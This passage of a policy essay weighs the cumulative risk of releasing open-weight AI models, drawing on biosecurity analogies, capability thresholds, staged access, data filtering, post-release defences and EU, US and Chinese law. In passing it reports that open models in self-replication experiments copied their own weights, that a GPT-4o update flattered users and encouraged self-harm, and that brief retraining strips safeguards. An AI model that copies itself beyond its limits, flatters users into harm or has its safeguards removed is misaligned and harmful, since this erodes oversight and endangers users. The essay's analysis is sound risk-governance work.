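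The main argument for a cutoff is that without one, a tiny chance of enormous harm can outweigh everything else, so anyone could block a decision by describing a terrible enough outcome. Withholding a model also carries a tiny chance of enormous harm, since the model might have helped someone prevent a pandemic. Most people ignore sufficiently small probabilities when they cross a road, and Bradley Monton defends doing so in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019).

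Parfit's reply fits open-weight releases well. He imagined nuclear reactor designers who ignored every chance of one in a million or less. If each reactor had many parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the designers would ignore all these risks and a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. Lundgren and Stefánsson go further in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), arguing that such cutoffs either tell people to ignore risks that plainly matter or are impossible for ordinary people to apply.

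But the size of a risk depends on how finely someone divides it. Suppose each release has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to lasting harm, which is below Buffon's cutoff. At 400 notable releases a year, the higher of the two rates given earlier, the cumulative risk over ten years would be about 18% if the outcomes were independent. A cutoff may be defensible for a one-time decision, but for releases it makes more sense to apply it to the whole series.

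That requires somebody to decide how much total risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and recommends eventually expressing it as probability multiplied by severity. If society accepted a 1% chance of lasting harm from the next 100 releases combined, each could carry a risk of about 0.01%. If developers instead treated the full 1% as the allowance for each release, the cumulative risk could reach 63%. Nobody currently has the authority to divide up such an allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it examined below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could check.

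### Which models to publish

Biosecurity agencies rely on three kinds of measure against invasive species, and each has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Aim | Biosecurity practice | Counterpart for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky introductions | Assessing new plants before import, quarantine | Capability thresholds, pre-release testing, staged access |
| Lower chance of harm from each | Treating ballast water, stocking only sterile fish | Removing hazardous training data, tamper resistance, controls at hosting sites |
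| Faster detection and response | Surveys, killing new populations | Incident reporting, security updates, screening DNA orders |

When the cumulative risk is small, halving the number of releases reduces it about as much as halving the chance of harm from each. For 100 releases that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, either change would lower the cumulative risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. But releases are not equally dangerous. In the earlier example, where one release in every ten carried about 92% of the group's expected harm, withholding that one would reduce expected harm far more than withholding the other nine.

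A capability threshold is meant to identify that one release. Australia similarly assesses how likely a new plant species is to become a weed before letting anyone import it. For AI, Tse and colleagues propose three zones. A developer would publish a "green" model in full, restrict or stage access to a "yellow" one, and suspend the release of a "red" one. They recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still monitor users and close accounts if its judgement proves wrong. They would judge a model by the worst that a skilled team could make it do, including after further training.

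Tse and colleagues suggest the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. This could bring back the moving baseline, because as closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous ability would move into the lighter category. They partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Their framework also leaves out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse than keeping the weights private. The self-replication experiments give some reason to reconsider this, since the open models in them could copy their own weights and the closed ones could not.

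Thresholds depend on tests, which can miss dangerous models and flag harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would stop eight dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, and let two dangerous ones through. Whether it is worth stopping about six harmless models for each dangerous one depends on how bad the harm would be. It clearly is if the harm could be an epidemic, but not if it would be a slight increase in spam. Testing doesn't reduce the risk if the developer publishes the model regardless, and Zhang notes that although official bodies regard restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, no clear mechanism exists for acting on that view.

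Staged access works like quarantine. A grower may have to keep an imported plant in a closed greenhouse until any disease has had time to appear, and a developer can run a new model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an online service, and the weights came last. This order lets a developer withdraw a model if testers find problems, which it can't do once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside tests found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

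But quarantine catches only problems that appear before it ends. People who use a model through a website can't retrain it, so this stage reveals little about what attackers will do once they can. *Beyond the Binary* suggests two intermediate options for the most capable models. One is to let only verified researchers download the weights, as medical databases do with patient records. The other is a sandbox, where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. The first option fails if one dishonest or careless person leaks the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. A sandbox avoids that risk but prevents some of the research that open weights make possible.

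### Making each release less dangerous

Other measures are meant to make introductions safer rather than prevent them. Ships must treat their ballast water so that few living organisms remain when they discharge it. Many US states allow people to stock ponds with grass carp only if the fish are sterile, because sterile fish cannot found a population even if they escape.

The closest equivalent of a sterile fish is a model that never learned anything dangerous. Developers can remove hazardous material, such as detailed virology, from a model's training text. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

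The results are mixed, however. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and its researchers found the filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science seems to make a lasting difference, while removing a narrow topic, or examples of toxic language, does not. Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter out because it is mostly the same knowledge needed to secure a system. Filtering also can't stop someone from giving the model the missing information later. If an attacker pastes in a dangerous document, a capable model may be able to use it.

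Safeguards that developers add after training are weaker. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading versions by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those methods had only hidden the knowledge. Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it slow and expensive. A newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the release, but so far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

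Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can make a published model harder to get by removing it. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to determined attackers, who can find copies elsewhere. In the earlier example of a model with a million users, losing 90% of them at random would lower the chance of at least one lasting harm only from 1% to 0.63%, but if the model was capable of harm, it would cut the average number of harmful uses from ten to one. Removal is therefore more useful against common harms such as sexual deepfakes, where every victim counts separately, than against a catastrophe that one determined person could cause. The sites also have trouble keeping track of modified versions. Use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads one, according to Tse and colleagues.

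### Finding and limiting harm after release

The measures described so far don't reduce the risk from dangerous models that are already public, but stronger defences can. If companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, an attacker faces the same obstacle whether the instructions came from a 2024 model, a 2026 model or a textbook. A defence that halved the success rate of one kind of attack would halve the risk of that attack from every past and future release, provided attackers didn't find a way around it.

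Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how well such defences work against AI-assisted attacks. Organisations already have tested procedures for responding to hackers, but tools for recognising AI-generated images and text are less developed. Google's AI system Big Sleep, which searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But the same ability can help attackers, and one study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defences also tend to attract too little money, because everybody benefits from them but no one company benefits enough to pay for them.

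Early detection is harder for open-weight models than for weeds and mussels. A survey team can find foreign mussels by looking under a jetty, but nobody can inspect every private computer for a model. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as watching how people misuse comparable closed models and which variants appear on public sites. A watermark in the weights can sometimes show which model a copy came from, though people can remove it. These methods may reveal a common kind of misuse, but they would probably miss a single careful attacker.

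Eradication, the last resort in biosecurity, has no close counterpart for open-weight models. In 1999, officials in Darwin, Australia, found black-striped mussels in local marinas. They were able to close the marinas and poison the water because the mussels were still in a few enclosed places, and the mussels did not establish themselves. The weights of an open model may be on millions of machines whose owners are unknown. Even if governments deleted 99.99% of 3 million copies, 300 would remain. Three hundred mussels scattered across the world might well die out, but any one of the remaining copies could be duplicated to replace all those deleted.

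Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even if every copy had been deleted, one government could not prove it to another. Governments would then have to control the machines that could run the model, and Barnett points out that a model trained on tens of thousands of specialised chips may need only a few to run. He concludes that governments should be ready to stop anyone from training such models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. His proposal to monitor chips internationally goes much further than most governments have considered, but his argument about deletion doesn't depend on it.

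Officials can still shut down running copies, which would matter if agents ever formed a population, but the stored files would remain. Controls on chips could make large models harder to run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right points. Chip controls would do less about small models that run on ordinary computers.

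### What the main parties want

More than 270 organisations had signed the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories ask US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, arguing that downloadable models give more people access to AI and more control over how they use it. The difficulty is deciding when a restriction is premature. If restrictions must wait for proof of a disaster, they will come too late for the models that made it possible, but if a theoretical possibility is enough, governments could restrict almost anything, and the people who use open models today would be worse off.

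Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", Cybernews reports. For a given model, he is probably right about misuse, because publishing the weights removes controls without adding any. But that doesn't establish how large the added risk is, or whether the help to defenders outweighs it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers targeted controls to a ban. A rule aimed at a few dangerous abilities could leave nearly all of the roughly 3 million models on Hugging Face alone, while a ban would also cover translation tools and speech recognition. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) also asks whether governments could implement a ban at all.

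*Beyond the Binary* and the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 both take positions between unrestricted release and a ban. *Beyond the Binary* would open each model only as far as its developer can show is safe, and accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to publish at all. It gives government AI safety institutes a central role in setting the thresholds, while Tse and colleagues write mainly for developers. Their framework is more notable because of Z.ai's involvement. Z.ai publishes some of the most capable open models, and it has endorsed a rule that would sometimes require it to stop publishing them. However, the rule is voluntary, and Z.ai would apply it to its own models.

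In the US, much of the debate is about China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. A congressional report of November 2026, described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), also recommends building up American alternatives. The report found that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace in August, and that American models could cost up to 30 times as much. Restricting only American developers would therefore leave American companies with plenty of other open models to use.

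A safer American model could reduce accidents if companies switched to it, but an attacker could keep using an older model without safeguards, just as planting a harmless shrub does not remove the invasive one next to it.

### What the law requires

Rules in the EU, the US and China mostly regulate one model, company or service at a time, and none appears to limit the combined risk from releases by different developers.

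The EU has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, allows developers to publish weights and exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must test them, including against deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

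A company that modifies someone else's model can become legally responsible for it as a new provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so by this measure most of the variants that worry critics would not make their developers new providers.

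The US federal government has mainly encouraged open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The NTIA wrote it under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. His administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 supports open-weight models and calls for testing advanced models for national security risks. No federal law requires developers to keep a model's weights private once its abilities pass a set level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks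 and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), apply to services offered to the public in China. They deal largely with content, personal data and intellectual property, and mostly don't cover a developer that only publishes weights for others to run. The third version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued in September 2026 by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, addresses such developers more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of the models they download, and specify prohibited uses. These are only recommendations, and a list of prohibited uses has little effect on somebody who has already downloaded the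 model and intends to misuse it.
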